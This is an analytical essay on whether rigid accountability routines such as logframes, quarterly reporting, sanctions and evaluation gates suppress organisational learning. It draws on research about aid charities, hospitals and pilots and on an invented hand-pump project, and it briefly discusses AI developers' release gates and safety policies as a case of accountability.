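# Do Rigid Accountability Routines Suppress Organisational Learning?

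## What accountability routines and organisational learning are

An accountability routine is a fixed procedure by which people report to someone with power over them, who then judges them. Examples include a plan agreed before work starts, figures due every quarter, and a review that a project must pass before it can continue. Organisations that spend other people's money, or whose mistakes can hurt the public, usually have to answer to somebody, and they do much of this through such routines. An aid charity answers to the governments and foundations that fund it, a hospital to its inspectors, and an airline to a safety regulator.

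Critics say these routines stop organisations from learning from their failures. Defenders say that without the routines, nobody would look at most of the failures. Some of this disagreement may arise because the two camps do not always mean the same thing by "accountability", "learning" or "rigid".

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum is whoever they answer to, such as a minister, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can check for these features, which makes the definition narrower than everyday speech, where "accountability" is often little more than a word of praise. For Bovens, the possibility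 of a penalty or reward, even if the forum never applies one, separates holding someone to account from merely receiving information from them. On this definition, a report posted on a website for no one in particular is transparency but not yet accountability.

Upward accountability means answering to funders, superiors or regulators, rather than to colleagues or the people an organisation serves. Bovens has a similar category, vertical accountability, for cases where the forum (the body to which an actor answers) holds formal power over the actor. He treats many inspectors and auditors as a related but separate case, because they often depend on a minister or parliament to enforce their findings. Ebrahim (2003), in *Accountability in practice*, reviewed five ways in which non-governmental organisations give account: reports, evaluations, participation, self-regulation and social audits.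 He concluded that practice had favoured accountability to donors, while the mechanisms for answering to the people served remained underdeveloped. Pilon and Brouard point out, however, that contrasting types of accountability, such as upward and downward or functional and strategic, often complement each other in practice.

Accountability systems also differ in what the forum judges. Under process accountability people answer for how they decided, and under outcome accountability for how things turned out. An engineer drilling a well would have to show under the first that she surveyed the site and drilled to the standard, and under the second that the well produces water. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that most real systems combine the two but emphasise one. They report that supporters of process accountability think it unfair and wasteful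 to hold people responsible for results they could not control, since that rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people judged on procedure start to follow it as a ritual, and then excuse bad results by saying that they followed best practice.

Bovens counts learning among the purposes of accountability, along with democratic control and preventing abuse of power. On this view, regular questioning confronts officials with information about their own work and makes them think about it. But he also allows that the purposes can conflict, and that too much emphasis on controlling corruption can lead to a proceduralism that hampers an organisation's ability to reflect. His paper therefore contains both the defenders' claim and the critics', but little evidence for either. It is a conceptual paper about European government, and Bovens himself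 remarks on how little systematic comparison had been done.

### Organisational learning

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, wrote that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors. Robinson, in *Single and Double Loop Learning*, explains that an error in this sense is a mismatch between what people intended an action to achieve and what it achieved. A slightly broader definition of organisational learning is a lasting change in how an organisation acts, caused by its experience.

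Under the broader definition, a lesson that sits unused in a file does not count as learning, because it has not changed how the organisation acts. The change does not have to be a good one, however. A charity that loses a grant after an honest report, and sends only good news from then on, has changed how it acts because of what it experienced. Argyris would not call that learning, because the error remains. Critics who complain that routines suppress learning mean learning in his sense, where a failure leads people to fix something.

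Argyris and Donald Schön divided learning into two types, which Argyris explains with a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Single-loop learning means correcting actions to meet a given goal, as the thermostat does when it turns the heat on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. Double-loop learning means questioning the goal itself or the assumptions behind it, such as whether 68 degrees is the right setting. According to Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning*, a summary of their 1978 book, the term "double-loop learning" appeared in 1974, and both terms appeared in a 1976 paper by Argyris.

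Argyris thought that most learning in organisations is single-loop, and that people design management information systems, quality controls and audits for that kind of learning. He describes a large newspaper whose top managers were fighting each other and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the conflict. He doubted it, but helped them find the technical advice. A year later, certain errors had gone, but the harder ones remained. They now involved the new financial system as well, and were more difficult to discuss than before. This is a single case described by a consultant who had predicted the result, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about information systems in general.

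Kubera (2019), in *Learning and Accountability*, pairs types of learning with types of accountability. Accountability to funders usually goes with the single-loop question of whether the organisation is doing things right, meaning on plan, within budget and within the rules. Accountability to the people a project affects more often raises the double-loop question of whether the organisation is doing the right things. Kubera also includes a case with no learning, in which managers commission an evaluation to justify a decision they have already made. She derives these pairings from definitions and earlier literature and does not measure them in any organisation, so they are best treated as a guess about what one would find.

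### The logframe, with an invented example

Many aid agencies write down their promises in a logical framework, or logframe, a table that fixes a project's goals, indicators, means of checking and assumptions in advance. The logframe suits results-based management, which means running an organisation by measuring its results against targets set beforehand.

Suppose a charity wins a three-year grant to put a hand pump in each of 200 villages. (The project and all its figures are invented.) Its logframe might look like this.

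| Level | What the charity promises | Indicator | Means of checking | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer small children fall ill from dirty water | Cases of diarrhoea in under-fives fall by a quarter | Clinic registers | The district keeps the water supply going after the grant ends |
| Purpose | Households drink clean water all year | 80% of households draw their drinking water from a pump | Household survey at the end of year three | Dirty water, rather than food or poor sanitation, causes most of the illness |
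| Outputs | 200 hand pumps | Number of pumps installed | Contractors' completion certificates | Spare parts reach the villages, and someone can fit them |
| Activities | Survey sites, drill boreholes, install pumps, train caretakers | Boreholes drilled and money spent, against the plan | Invoices and monthly site reports | Groundwater lies where the survey put it |

The table runs from bottom to top, and each assumption must hold for one level to lead to the next. If the charity does the drilling and installation, and the groundwater is where the survey located it, the district gets 200 pumps. If the district has the pumps, and spare parts reach the villages, households drink clean water. If they do, and dirty water was making the children ill, fewer children fall ill. The assumption in the top row is about whether the gain will last.

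Halfway through year two, all 200 pumps have been installed, but 40 stand idle because their seals have worn out and nobody in the district sells replacements. If each pump serves 250 people, 10,000 people have gone back to using the pond. The indicator "pumps installed" is still correctly recorded as 100%, and the charity's quarterly report to its donor is accurate.

The table includes the exact cause of the trouble in its assumption about spare parts, but that assumption has no indicator, so nobody has to report on it. The household survey would pick up the missing water, but not for another year and a half. Kubera distinguishes outputs, the direct products of a programme (her example is medical equipment), from outcomes, the difference those products make, such as better health care. The charity's donor was watching an output. Kubera suggests that a shift towards measuring outcomes can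 make double-loop learning possible even in reports to funders, particularly when someone has worked out properly how the inputs lead to the outcomes.

The logframe itself is not necessarily to blame. If the two parties had chosen "pumps that give water on the day of an unannounced visit" as their indicator, it would have read 80%, and somebody would have had to explain the gap. The development economist Howard White makes this point more generally in an essay in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (KIT Publishers, 2005). He is sceptical of results-based management applied blindly and does not consider the logframe a universal remedy, but he argues that an agency that uses one properly has to examine its own programmes critically. Other contributors to the book disagree about indicators. Chris Whitehouse attacks them with a fable about a queen ant who starts to measure how much each ant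 helps to move a dead cockroach and shares out the meat accordingly. Thomas Winderl wrote a reply defending indicators.

A single-loop response to the 40 pumps would be to buy seals, send a mechanic round, and perhaps keep spare parts at the district office. The charity would still promise 200 pumps, and it would get better at keeping that promise. This is obviously the right thing to do first for the people at the pond.

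A double-loop response questions the promise itself. Perhaps the charity should have promised days of running water per year instead of a number of pumps. It may also have been wrong to assume that a village can maintain an imported pump. In that case, 120 pumps with paid maintenance would serve people better than 200 without, as would a simpler model with parts sold in the local market. Any of these changes means rewriting the logframe, which the charity can't do alone because the donor has signed it. The line between single-loop and double-loop responses can blur. Changing the indicator from "installed" to "working" might be a small fix to the reporting, or it might mean that both parties have realised what the project is for.

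### Near-misses, just culture and evaluation gates

The forty idle pumps are a failure that has already happened, but hospitals, airlines and space agencies also try to learn from near-misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a nurse picks up the wrong vial, rereads the label and puts it back. This event carries the same information as an accident would, without harming the patient, but usually only the nurse knows about it, and she has to decide whether to tell anyone. If nobody acts on near-misses, people can gradually come to accept these warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed them, which is called normalisation of deviance.

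Some employers try to make it safer to speak up by adopting a just culture, a policy that protects people who report honest errors and reserves sanctions for recklessness or intent. It protects the nurse who reports the vial, but not a colleague who came to work drunk. The policy changes which conduct is punished, but accountability in Bovens's sense remains, since both may have to explain themselves and the colleague may lose her job.

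An evaluation gate is a test or review that must be passed before work may continue or a product may be released, whereas a quarterly report covers work already done. Bovens describes accountability as mostly retrospective, but he mentions ministers who have to justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate. He also lists the power to block a decision among the possible consequences. A gate therefore fits his definition as long as someone has to justify the work to someone else who can block it. An automatic test with no one to answer to would be a control, but not a form of accountability.

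Companies that build large AI models work through a cycle with several such gates. During training, staff test the model at intervals to see what it can do. They then test it for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is one such policy. Managers decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. The company publishes a system card, which describes the model and reports on the tests. After release, staff and automated systems monitor how people use the model. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, for example, included software to search past exchanges for misuse and a procedure for quickly blocking newly discovered ways around the safeguards.

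This cycle is an awkward case of upward accountability because the developer may write the thresholds, run the tests and make the release decision itself. The cycle can be voluntary and still count as accountability, since Bovens accepts self-imposed obligations such as voluntary audits. But it needs a forum, meaning somebody outside the team who can question the results and whose judgement has consequences. Where the forum is weak, a published threshold might still matter as a forcing function, a public target or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off.

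### What "rigid" means, and what to measure

The water charity's routine might be rigid in three ways. The two parties might have fixed its content in advance, settling on 200 pumps before drilling began. The donor might enforce it with a sanction, withholding the last payment if the count falls short. Or the routine might be hard to revise, if a new indicator needs a new contract and nine months of correspondence.

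These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. An airline can fix the exact wording of a pilot's checklist and still revise it within weeks of an incident. A manager who sacks people on a whim applies heavy sanctions without a fixed plan. Some logframes carry no penalty, yet nobody manages to amend them. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability an omnibus term for several variables: who answers to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Fixing a plan in advance falls under the ground rules, and sanctions fall under the consequences. Ease of revision has no obvious place in that list, so a researcher who works from it could easily leave it out.

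The effects may well differ too. A sanction gives the field engineer a reason not to report the idle pumps. With a plan fixed in advance, he may be willing to report them but have no place on his form to do so. Slow revision causes harm later, when everyone knows about the pumps but the budget still doesn't cover seals.

That last case shows why learning needs more than one measurement. Researchers can ask whether people report problems, whether anyone draws lessons from the reports, and whether practice changes. In the water project, the engineer writes to head office about the 40 pumps, head office works out that the seals are sold only in the capital, and the next project budgets for parts. Either of the first two steps can happen without the next one following.

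Reports are the easiest of the three to count but the hardest to interpret, because a rise can mean that more is going wrong or that people are more willing to report problems. Lessons are recorded in evaluations and reviews, but even a well-written one may go unread. Only a change in practice meets the definition of organisational learning, and even that can be misleading. If the donor orders all its grantees to stock seals, practice changes at this charity without anyone there having understood why the pumps failed, and next year the pump rods may fail instead.

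The question is whether a routine that is fixed in advance, backed with sanctions or hard to revise makes people less likely to report problems, draw lessons or change practice than they would be under some alternative. The answer depends heavily on the alternative. The invented logframe does badly compared with an arrangement in which a donor telephones the engineer every month and lets him move money between budget lines, but it looks much better compared with one in which a charity drills 200 holes, leaves, and never has to tell anyone how many pumps it installed.

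## Why fixed routines might block learning, and why they might help

Critics of fixed routines describe at least six ways a routine could block learning, and defenders describe at least four ways it could help. Most of these causal claims break down into testable steps. A few have mathematical models behind them, while others rest on plausible reasoning and some memorable anecdotes.

### Effort moves to the measured task

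The critics' best-developed claim is that when a funder attaches money or praise to the work it can count, staff shift their limited hours towards that work. They then have less time for work the funder can't count, including finding out why something failed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied the mathematics. One of their main examples is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would push out curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a principal (an employer or funder) hires an agent who divides effort between two tasks. The principal can measure the first task, with some error, but can't measure the second at all. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. The rate that produces the largest joint gain is

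α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how steeply each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more tiring one task becomes when the agent works more on the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the error in the measurement. The denominator reflects the older point that tying a cautious person's pay to a noisy measure is expensive.

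The new idea is in the numerator, which is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort.

In the water charity example, with invented figures and perfect measurement, the denominator is 1. An extra unit of effort on installing pumps is worth 6 to the donor, and an extra unit on investigating breakdowns is worth 8. If each unit of installing displaces half a unit of investigating, the best rate is 6 − 4 = 2. If it displaces three quarters of a unit, the best rate is zero, and the donor should pay no bonus per pump even though it can count pumps perfectly. But the two tasks might help each other, for example if engineers who install pumps notice worn seals on the way. If each unit of installing adds half a unit of investigating, the best rate is 6 +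 4 = 10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using the example of a contractor who remodels a house. They assume that he can switch effort freely between finishing on time and paying attention to detail, and that the job is worthless without attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all his effort to speed, so the best contract is a flat fee. This relies on people willingly doing some work without a bonus. They point out that commercial building contracts commonly reward timely completion while home remodelling contracts rarely do, and suggest that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better. They concede that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design.

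The agent in this model decides once how to divide effort and never learns anything, so the model applies to learning only if a reader treats learning as the unmeasured task. That seems fair for the hours an engineer might spend on broken pumps, but less so when people learn something new from the measurement itself. It would count against the claim if a donor started paying per pump and the time spent investigating breakdowns held steady or rose.

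Perrin's *Bringing accountability up to date with the realities of public sector management* collects real cases of this kind of shift. Some call centres cut off callers they could not answer within the target time. Britain's Work Programme paid contractors only when they placed welfare recipients in jobs, and an independent evaluation found that the recipients closest to employment got the most help while those with the greatest need got very little. These cases show worse service more clearly than they show lost learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The charity could pay its drilling crew by results and keep an engineer on a fixed salary to find out why pumps fail.

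### Close control reduces initiative

Learning also requires someone to gather information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who both look for a good project. The boss has formal authority, the right to decide. She finds out which projects are good with probability E, he does so with probability e, and each must work harder to raise that probability. She picks her own favourite if she is informed and otherwise approves whatever he recommends, which gives him "real" authority.

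His effort therefore makes a difference only when she is uninformed. His reward for trying slightly harder is (1 − E)b, where E is her chance of being informed and b is his benefit from the project he prefers. If she raises E from 20% to 80%, that reward drops from 0.8b to 0.2b, and he investigates less. The model doesn't determine whether her added control matters more to her than his lost initiative.

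Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, applies this trade-off to foreign aid. Field staff pick up what he calls soft information, which a skilled observer can use but nobody else can verify, and they won't bother to gather it if they can't act on it. In his hypothetical example, an agency runs a youth training programme with a government minister. A well-informed field worker senses that the minister is about to lose his job and brings more career civil servants onto the steering committee, so that the next minister is less likely to sideline the programme. A field worker under tight control would be less likely to foresee the minister's departure and less able to prepare for it.

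Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better, with no offsetting loss. The trade-off therefore applies much less to doing what everyone already knows they should do than to discovering what to do. If closely supervised field workers reported as many unexpected problems to head office as loosely supervised ones, the theory would look wrong even for discovery.

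Managers may also struggle to make a promise of freedom believable. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. If that is right, staff will probably gauge how free they are by what happened the last time someone used their own judgement.

### People hide errors

The next mechanism can be shown with arithmetic. Suppose a hospital has 100 near-misses a month. A nurse who reports one gets a benefit, b, perhaps because the pharmacy then changes a confusing label. She also faces a probability, q, of a sanction that would do her an amount of harm, F. She reports the near-miss if b is greater than qF. Assume b is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the 100 near-misses.

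If the chance of a sanction is 10% and the penalty is 40, then qF = 4. The benefit of reporting is above 4 for 60 of the near-misses, so the hospital gets 60 reports. Managers then double the penalty, which raises qF to 8, and only 20 reports come in. The recorded count has fallen by two-thirds, but there are still 100 near-misses. The hospital looks much safer on the manager's chart, but it has 40 fewer chances a month to find out what is going wrong.

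These situations can produce the same number of reports. A hospital with 100 near-misses and qF = 7 records 30 reports, and so does a hospital with 50 near-misses and qF = 4, even though the second is twice as safe.

Assuming a single value of F may even overstate how much the hospital learns. If penalties rise with the seriousness of the event, staff might face qF = 2 for a trivial slip and qF = 9 for a grave one. They would then report 80% of the trivial slips but only 10% of the grave ones, leaving the hospital with little information about serious events.

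However, the model makes the strong assumption that sanctions don't make anyone more careful. If doubling the penalty had also halved the near-misses to 50, the hospital would receive only 10 reports, and it really would be safer. To tell whether reports fell because staff were afraid or because they were more careful, someone has to count near-misses without relying on reports, for instance by watching a sample of drug rounds. If that count fell by the same proportion as the reports, hiding would not explain the drop.

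People may also keep quiet when they face no punishment. In an extension of Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate already knows something that would make his boss's search easier, but telling her raises the chance that she will be informed and overrule him. He tells her only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of b he can expect if she chooses, and e is his own chance of finding a good project. With β at 30% and e at 60%, he says nothing. If he held the right to decide, she couldn't overrule him, and he would gain from her being better informed. A just culture policy would lower q for honest mistakes but would do little about this kind of silence.

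### Plans, paperwork and passed gates

The remaining three mechanisms have less theory behind them. The first is that plans lock in early assumptions. Planners have to make assumptions when they know least, and the contract then ties money to the plan. When field staff discover that an assumption is wrong, they carry on because any change needs approval or counts as a failure. Perrin thinks that rigid plans are "almost certain to become out of date" when public programmes aim at outcomes. Bare complains that philanthropic foundations end up treating fidelity to process and plan as success.

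Kubera allows that fixed plans suit well-understood problems with only a few possible solutions. People also cling to their first ideas even when no contract requires it, so the plan may not be what blocks learning. To show that the plan is the cause, a researcher would have to find that organisations with fixed plans hold on to bad assumptions for longer than similar organisations without them.

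Paperwork takes time that people could spend thinking. *Learning from Evaluation*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, lists assigning and validating project ratings among the distractions from real learning. But an engineer who writes reports one day a week might not otherwise spend that day reflecting. If her donor halves the form and she uses the free hours to drill more boreholes, then paperwork wasn't the main obstacle to learning. For some people, the monthly report may be the only time they think about what went wrong.

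People may also treat a passed gate as proof of safety. Suppose 10 designs in 100 have a serious fault, and a test catches 7 of them while passing every sound design. Of the 93 designs that pass, 3 are faulty, so a pass cuts the risk from 10% to about 3%. That is useful evidence, but it is a mistake to treat 3% as zero and stop looking for faults. The mistake is worse if the test doesn't cover the kind of fault the designs have, because the risk after a pass is then still 10%.

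Perrin's example is the drilling company Transocean, which was partly responsible for the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. It gave its executives large bonuses and wrote in its annual report that, on its two statistical measures, it had recorded "the best year in safety performance in our company's history". Transocean used statistics rather than a gate, but inferring that a company is safe because it passed a gate is the same mistake. Repeated passes might also contribute to the normalisation of deviance, for which the Challenger space shuttle disaster is the standard example.

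A pass can also mean that nobody checked properly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with too many decisions has little time to inform herself and so approves many poor projects. The claim that a pass makes staff complacent would fail if they searched for faults as hard after it as before.

### How the same routines might help

Defenders can argue that the plan critics complain about also helps a team learn, because writing down what it expects makes a different result hard to overlook. If the water charity had predicted that 95% of its pumps would work after six months, 80% would have needed explaining. Without a prediction, the charity might have accepted 80% as a decent result in a difficult district. Despite his criticism, Perrin thinks performance measures can be useful if managers use them to raise questions, which they can then pursue with anything from a few telephone calls to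 a full evaluation. A prediction doesn't help if people explain away every gap between it and the result. A researcher could check whether teams that state predictions investigate bad results more often than teams that don't.

A deadline can force a review that people would otherwise put off. The Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) of the International Monetary Fund describes a similar effect in *Independent Evaluation and the Tension Between Accountability and Learning*. The Fund's managers and staff have occasionally acted on a topic while the evaluators were still studying it, which a 2006 report called "front-running". The IEO thinks this could be a positive result of its presence, but adds that it may mute the eventual findings. The IEO is describing its own influence, so its view warrants some caution. Staff who act before a report arrives may be fixing the problem or just preparing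 an answer, and if practice is the same a year later, they only prepared an answer.

Writing out a case should expose its weak points, because authors have to set down the support for each claim and a reader can see which claims have none. In the hand-pump logframe, though, the assumption about spare parts was written down and no one asked about it. A written case probably also needs a critical reader with enough time to read it. Writing would add nothing if such readers found no more faults in written cases than in spoken briefings.

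Finally, outside scrutiny can discourage concealment. In the reporting model, let p be the chance that an inspector discovers a near-miss that a nurse has kept quiet about, and G the extra penalty for hiding it. She now reports if b is greater than qF − pG. With qF = 8, a 25% chance of discovery and a penalty of 20 for hiding, the threshold falls from 8 to 3, and the hospital gets 70 reports instead of 20, even though the sanction for the error itself is as harsh as before. If inspections became more likely and reports did not rise, this mechanism would be in doubt.

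It depends on p, however, and p is close to zero when an overseer relies on the organisation's own reports. Eyben (2005), in *Donors' Learning Difficulties*, observes that elections help make governments face reality, but that no such check exists between donor governments and the people who use the aid. The villagers with idle pumps, for example, can't vote against the donor. Scrutiny can also become too hostile. The IEO quotes a warning from Picciotto, another writer on evaluation, that "name and shame" methods cut evaluators off from decision makers and from knowledge that people share only informally.

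### Ebrahim's argument about myopia

In *Accountability myopia*, Ebrahim (2005) argues that more accountability is not necessarily better. Writing about non-profits that provide services, he identifies two kinds of short-sightedness. One is to see accountability as a set of separate pairs, such as charity and donor or charity and ministry, instead of as a system of relations. The other is to see it as short-term rule-following instead of as a means to longer-term social change. He traces the effects on evaluation, one of the main ways such organisations give account.

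The first kind helps explain how reasonable demands can add up to an unreasonable load. Each of the water charity's five funders might ask for one modest report without seeing what the other four ask for. The second kind resembles Gent, Crescenzi and colleagues' model of non-governmental organisations that depend on donors. When funding cycles are short, an organisation's survival can depend heavily on showing that it caused some result within the cycle, which interferes with its long-term goals. Observers then mistake its response to the donor's terms for incompetence.

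This is not a case against accountability itself, and Ebrahim proposes a broader kind that includes organisational learning. His later work is consistent with that proposal. In *Placing the Normative Logics of Accountability in "Thick" Perspective* (2006), he writes that accountability mechanisms may still enable social change, and that researchers should judge them by their effects instead of the rhetoric around them. In *Towards a reflective accountability in NGOs* (2007), he looks at how an accountability system could encourage critical reflection.

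Kubera quotes the 2005 article, in which Ebrahim says that learning is more likely when "internal accountability to mission", rather than upward accountability to donors, guides an organisation's reporting. Under Bovens's definition, an organisation that answers only to its mission isn't accountable at all, because nobody outside can question it or impose consequences. A board could take on that role, but without one, Ebrahim's alternative removes the relationship that defenders think is beneficial.

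The claim that myopic accountability blocks learning can also be circular. If "myopic" just means the kind of accountability that stops people learning, the claim is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. To test it, researchers have to identify the myopic routines beforehand, by features such as how often reports fall due or whether the form has room for a change of plan.

Rule-following doesn't seem to be inevitable either. In *How does accountability affect mission*, Christensen and Ebrahim (2006) studied one non-profit that served immigrants and refugees. Donors' requirements did not necessarily help it achieve its mission, but its staff managed the tension by prioritising lateral accountability (answering to colleagues and peers), keeping some slack in their work, and tying evaluation closely to their job tasks. In *Organizational supererogation and the transformation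 of nonprofit accountability*, Horvath followed 200 randomly chosen non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2002 to 2016, while demands on them multiplied. The non-profits chafed at compulsory reporting, yet he describes organisations going beyond what their overseers demanded. This suggests more than mere compliance, although doing more than the rules require isn't the same as learning.

Ebrahim later narrowed the criticism of short-term measures. Ebrahim and Rangan (2010), in *The Limits of Nonprofit Impact*, suggest that some organisations should measure long-term impacts and others should focus on shorter-term outputs and outcomes. Ebrahim (2019), in *Measuring social change*, develops this with case studies. An emergency medical service knows fairly well what its actions achieve but has little control over patients' long-term outcomes, so it should standardise its work and measure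 the quality of its outputs. Short-term rule-following may therefore suit it well. A group that campaigns on global policy can't trace cause and effect so easily and needs a system that lets it adapt.

### When the two sides predict different results

In a stable setting the two sides don't disagree much. If pumps fail at a known rate for known reasons, a fixed plan locks in few mistakes and a stated prediction reveals few surprises. In an unpredictable setting, a plan should lock in more mistakes and a prediction should reveal more surprises, because early assumptions are more likely to be wrong. Honig expects tight control to do relatively worse as settings become less predictable. But a lot should depend on how easily people can revise the plan. If the donor approves changes within a week, then on the defenders' account a fixed prediction will help most where conditions are least certain.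 If approval takes nine months, then on the critics' account it will do the most harm there, because staff will have to carry on with a plan they know is wrong.

The second condition is what the sanction punishes. Perrin says the main problem with performance measures arises when consequences depend on hitting pre-set targets. In the reporting model, a heavier penalty for the error reduces the number of reports, while a heavier penalty for hiding it increases them, if inspectors have some chance of discovering the concealment. A study that records only whether sanctions were "strong" would combine the two penalties and might well find no effect.

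It also matters whether measured work crowds out unmeasured work. Paying for each pump installed should reduce the time spent investigating breakdowns if the two jobs compete for the same hours, and increase it if the installers also inspect old pumps. Both results are consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, so a researcher has to find out before the bonus begins whether the jobs compete for time or are done together.

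The last condition is what the organisation would do without the routine. If a charity's engineers already meet every Friday to discuss broken pumps, a compulsory quarterly review adds little, and preparing for it will probably displace a few of those meetings. The same review could be more useful at a charity whose engineers have never met to discuss broken pumps, because it might be their first chance to do so.

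## Experiments on people who must answer to a superior

An experimenter can give two groups the same task and tell only one of them that a superior will judge their performance. If the experimenter picks that group at random, a difference in what the groups learn should come from the accountability rather than from the sort of person who takes an accountable job. Field studies can rarely separate these two explanations. However, participants in experiments are often students, the task may last less than an hour, and their jobs are not at risk.

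### Pilots after a close call

The experiments closest to the critics' claim are about pilots and near accidents. Michael Morris and Paul Moore, then at Stanford, proposed that pilots learn from a close call by imagining how they could have reduced the danger, and that pilots who answer to a superior in their organisation do this less.

In psychology, a counterfactual is a thought about what might have been. It is upward if the imagined result is better than the real one, and self-focused if the thinker imagines having acted differently. Suppose a pilot flies into a headwind and lands with almost no fuel. "If I had rechecked the wind halfway, I would have stopped to refuel" is both upward and self-focused. "If the controller hadn't kept me circling" is upward, but it is about somebody else. "Five more minutes and the engine would have stopped" is not upward, because the imagined result is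 worse. The pilot can learn what to do differently next time only from the first thought.

To test this idea, Morris and Moore analysed the counterfactual thoughts and lessons in reports from a NASA database, which experienced pilots had filed after dangerous incidents. They also randomly assigned college students in a flight simulator to different conditions of accountability and measured how they responded to dangerous incidents. In both studies, as predicted, accountability to superiors reduced learning by making people think less often about how they themselves could have brought about a better outcome. Morris, Moore and Sim (1999), in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, add that pilots often thought about how a near accident could have gone worse as well as how it could have gone better, but only the thoughts about a better outcome helped them learn.

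The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Pilots who fly for an employer may differ from other pilots in their training, aircraft and routes, so the incident reports alone can't show that accountability made the difference. The simulator study addresses this problem through random assignment. The incident reports provide evidence of how experienced pilots react to real danger, which a simulator can't provide.

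The measure of learning in the reports is weaker. The same pilot writes both the thought about the past ("I should have rechecked the wind") and the lesson ("I now recheck the wind halfway") in one sitting, so someone who writes freely about himself will probably score high on both. A pilot may also leave out a self-critical thought because he doesn't know who will read it.

If Morris and Moore are right, though, accountability harms learning before anyone conceals a mistake. The nurse in the reporting model knows what went wrong and decides whether to tell anyone, but their accountable pilot is less likely to work out what went wrong. Protecting people who report would then help less than its designers hope, because people would have fewer lessons to report. The claim is about accountability that people find threatening, so it is relevant to sanctions but has little bearing on plans fixed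 in advance or rules that are slow to change.

### When self-criticism points to the wrong remedy

Self-criticism is useful to an organisation only if the person's own action needed fixing. Morris, Moore and Sim gave people a story about a factory that had started building a new lawn mower on its old assembly line. The mowers now arrived at irregular intervals, so some workers began reaching up the line to start early. One of them, Paul, lost his balance and knocked a mower onto some delicate instruments.

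Fifty-four undergraduates rated each possible remedy in turn and thought changing the work environment would be much more effective than changing the workers (5.51 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale). Only 13% rated changing the workers higher. Next, 58 management students completed the sentence "If only ... this accident would not have happened" before choosing a remedy. Among those who wrote about Paul's action, 56% chose to retrain the workers, compared with 13% of those who wrote about the assembly line. In a similar test on 93 museum visitors, the figures were 49% and 21%.

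Those figures could mean only that people who blame workers do so consistently. Morris and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 62 undergraduates to complete a sentence about the worker, a sentence about the line, or no sentence. Retraining was the preferred remedy for 24% of those who completed the sentence about the worker, 9% of those who completed the one about the line, and 12% of those given no sentence. Each group had only about 20 people, so the difference between the worker and line groups is roughly five people against two. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain. In a reversed version with 73 students, thinking about a remedy first did not change whom or what people blamed.

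Many industries respond to an accident by looking for its "root cause". A manager who has to report one reconstructs the chain of events and looks for the link that, if changed, would have prevented the accident. This is much the same as completing an "if only" sentence, and people find it easier to imagine a worker acting differently than a machine being different. An accountability routine that requires a root cause can therefore steer even a manager who is willing to be honest towards retraining. Morris and colleagues contrast this approach with comparing the accident to many other accidents and non-accidents, which can reveal causes that can't be seen in a single case.

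It also complicates the pilot studies. If a badly designed fuel gauge misled a pilot, his resolution to be more careful improves only his own flying and leaves the gauge in use. A colleague who blames the gauge would show less self-focused learning, but her report might be more useful to the airline.

### When answering to someone improves thinking

Many experiments have found that accountability helps. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the literature and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability is especially likely to reduce bias when people know before they form a view that they will have to justify it, they don't know what their audience thinks, and the audience judges how they reached the view.

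Timing matters because someone who hasn't decided yet can respond to the pressure by checking the facts, while someone who has already acted can only change how the action looks. Markman and Tetlock (2000), in *‘I couldn’t have known’*, made people accountable for a stock investment that went wrong for reasons nobody could have foreseen. They were particularly likely to say that they couldn't have known, and so to deny responsibility. The excuse was true here, so using it wasn't in itself a failure of judgement. The danger is that people will use the same excuse when they could have known. Incident reviews carry this risk because they always come after the action.

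The audience's opinion matters because the easiest way to satisfy a boss is to agree with her. If people don't know what she thinks, they have to prepare for a range of objections. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with professional staff from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to. Laboratory experiments often hide the audience's preferences on purpose, but that is hard to do at work. The water charity's staff, for example, can read the donor's preferences in the logframe.

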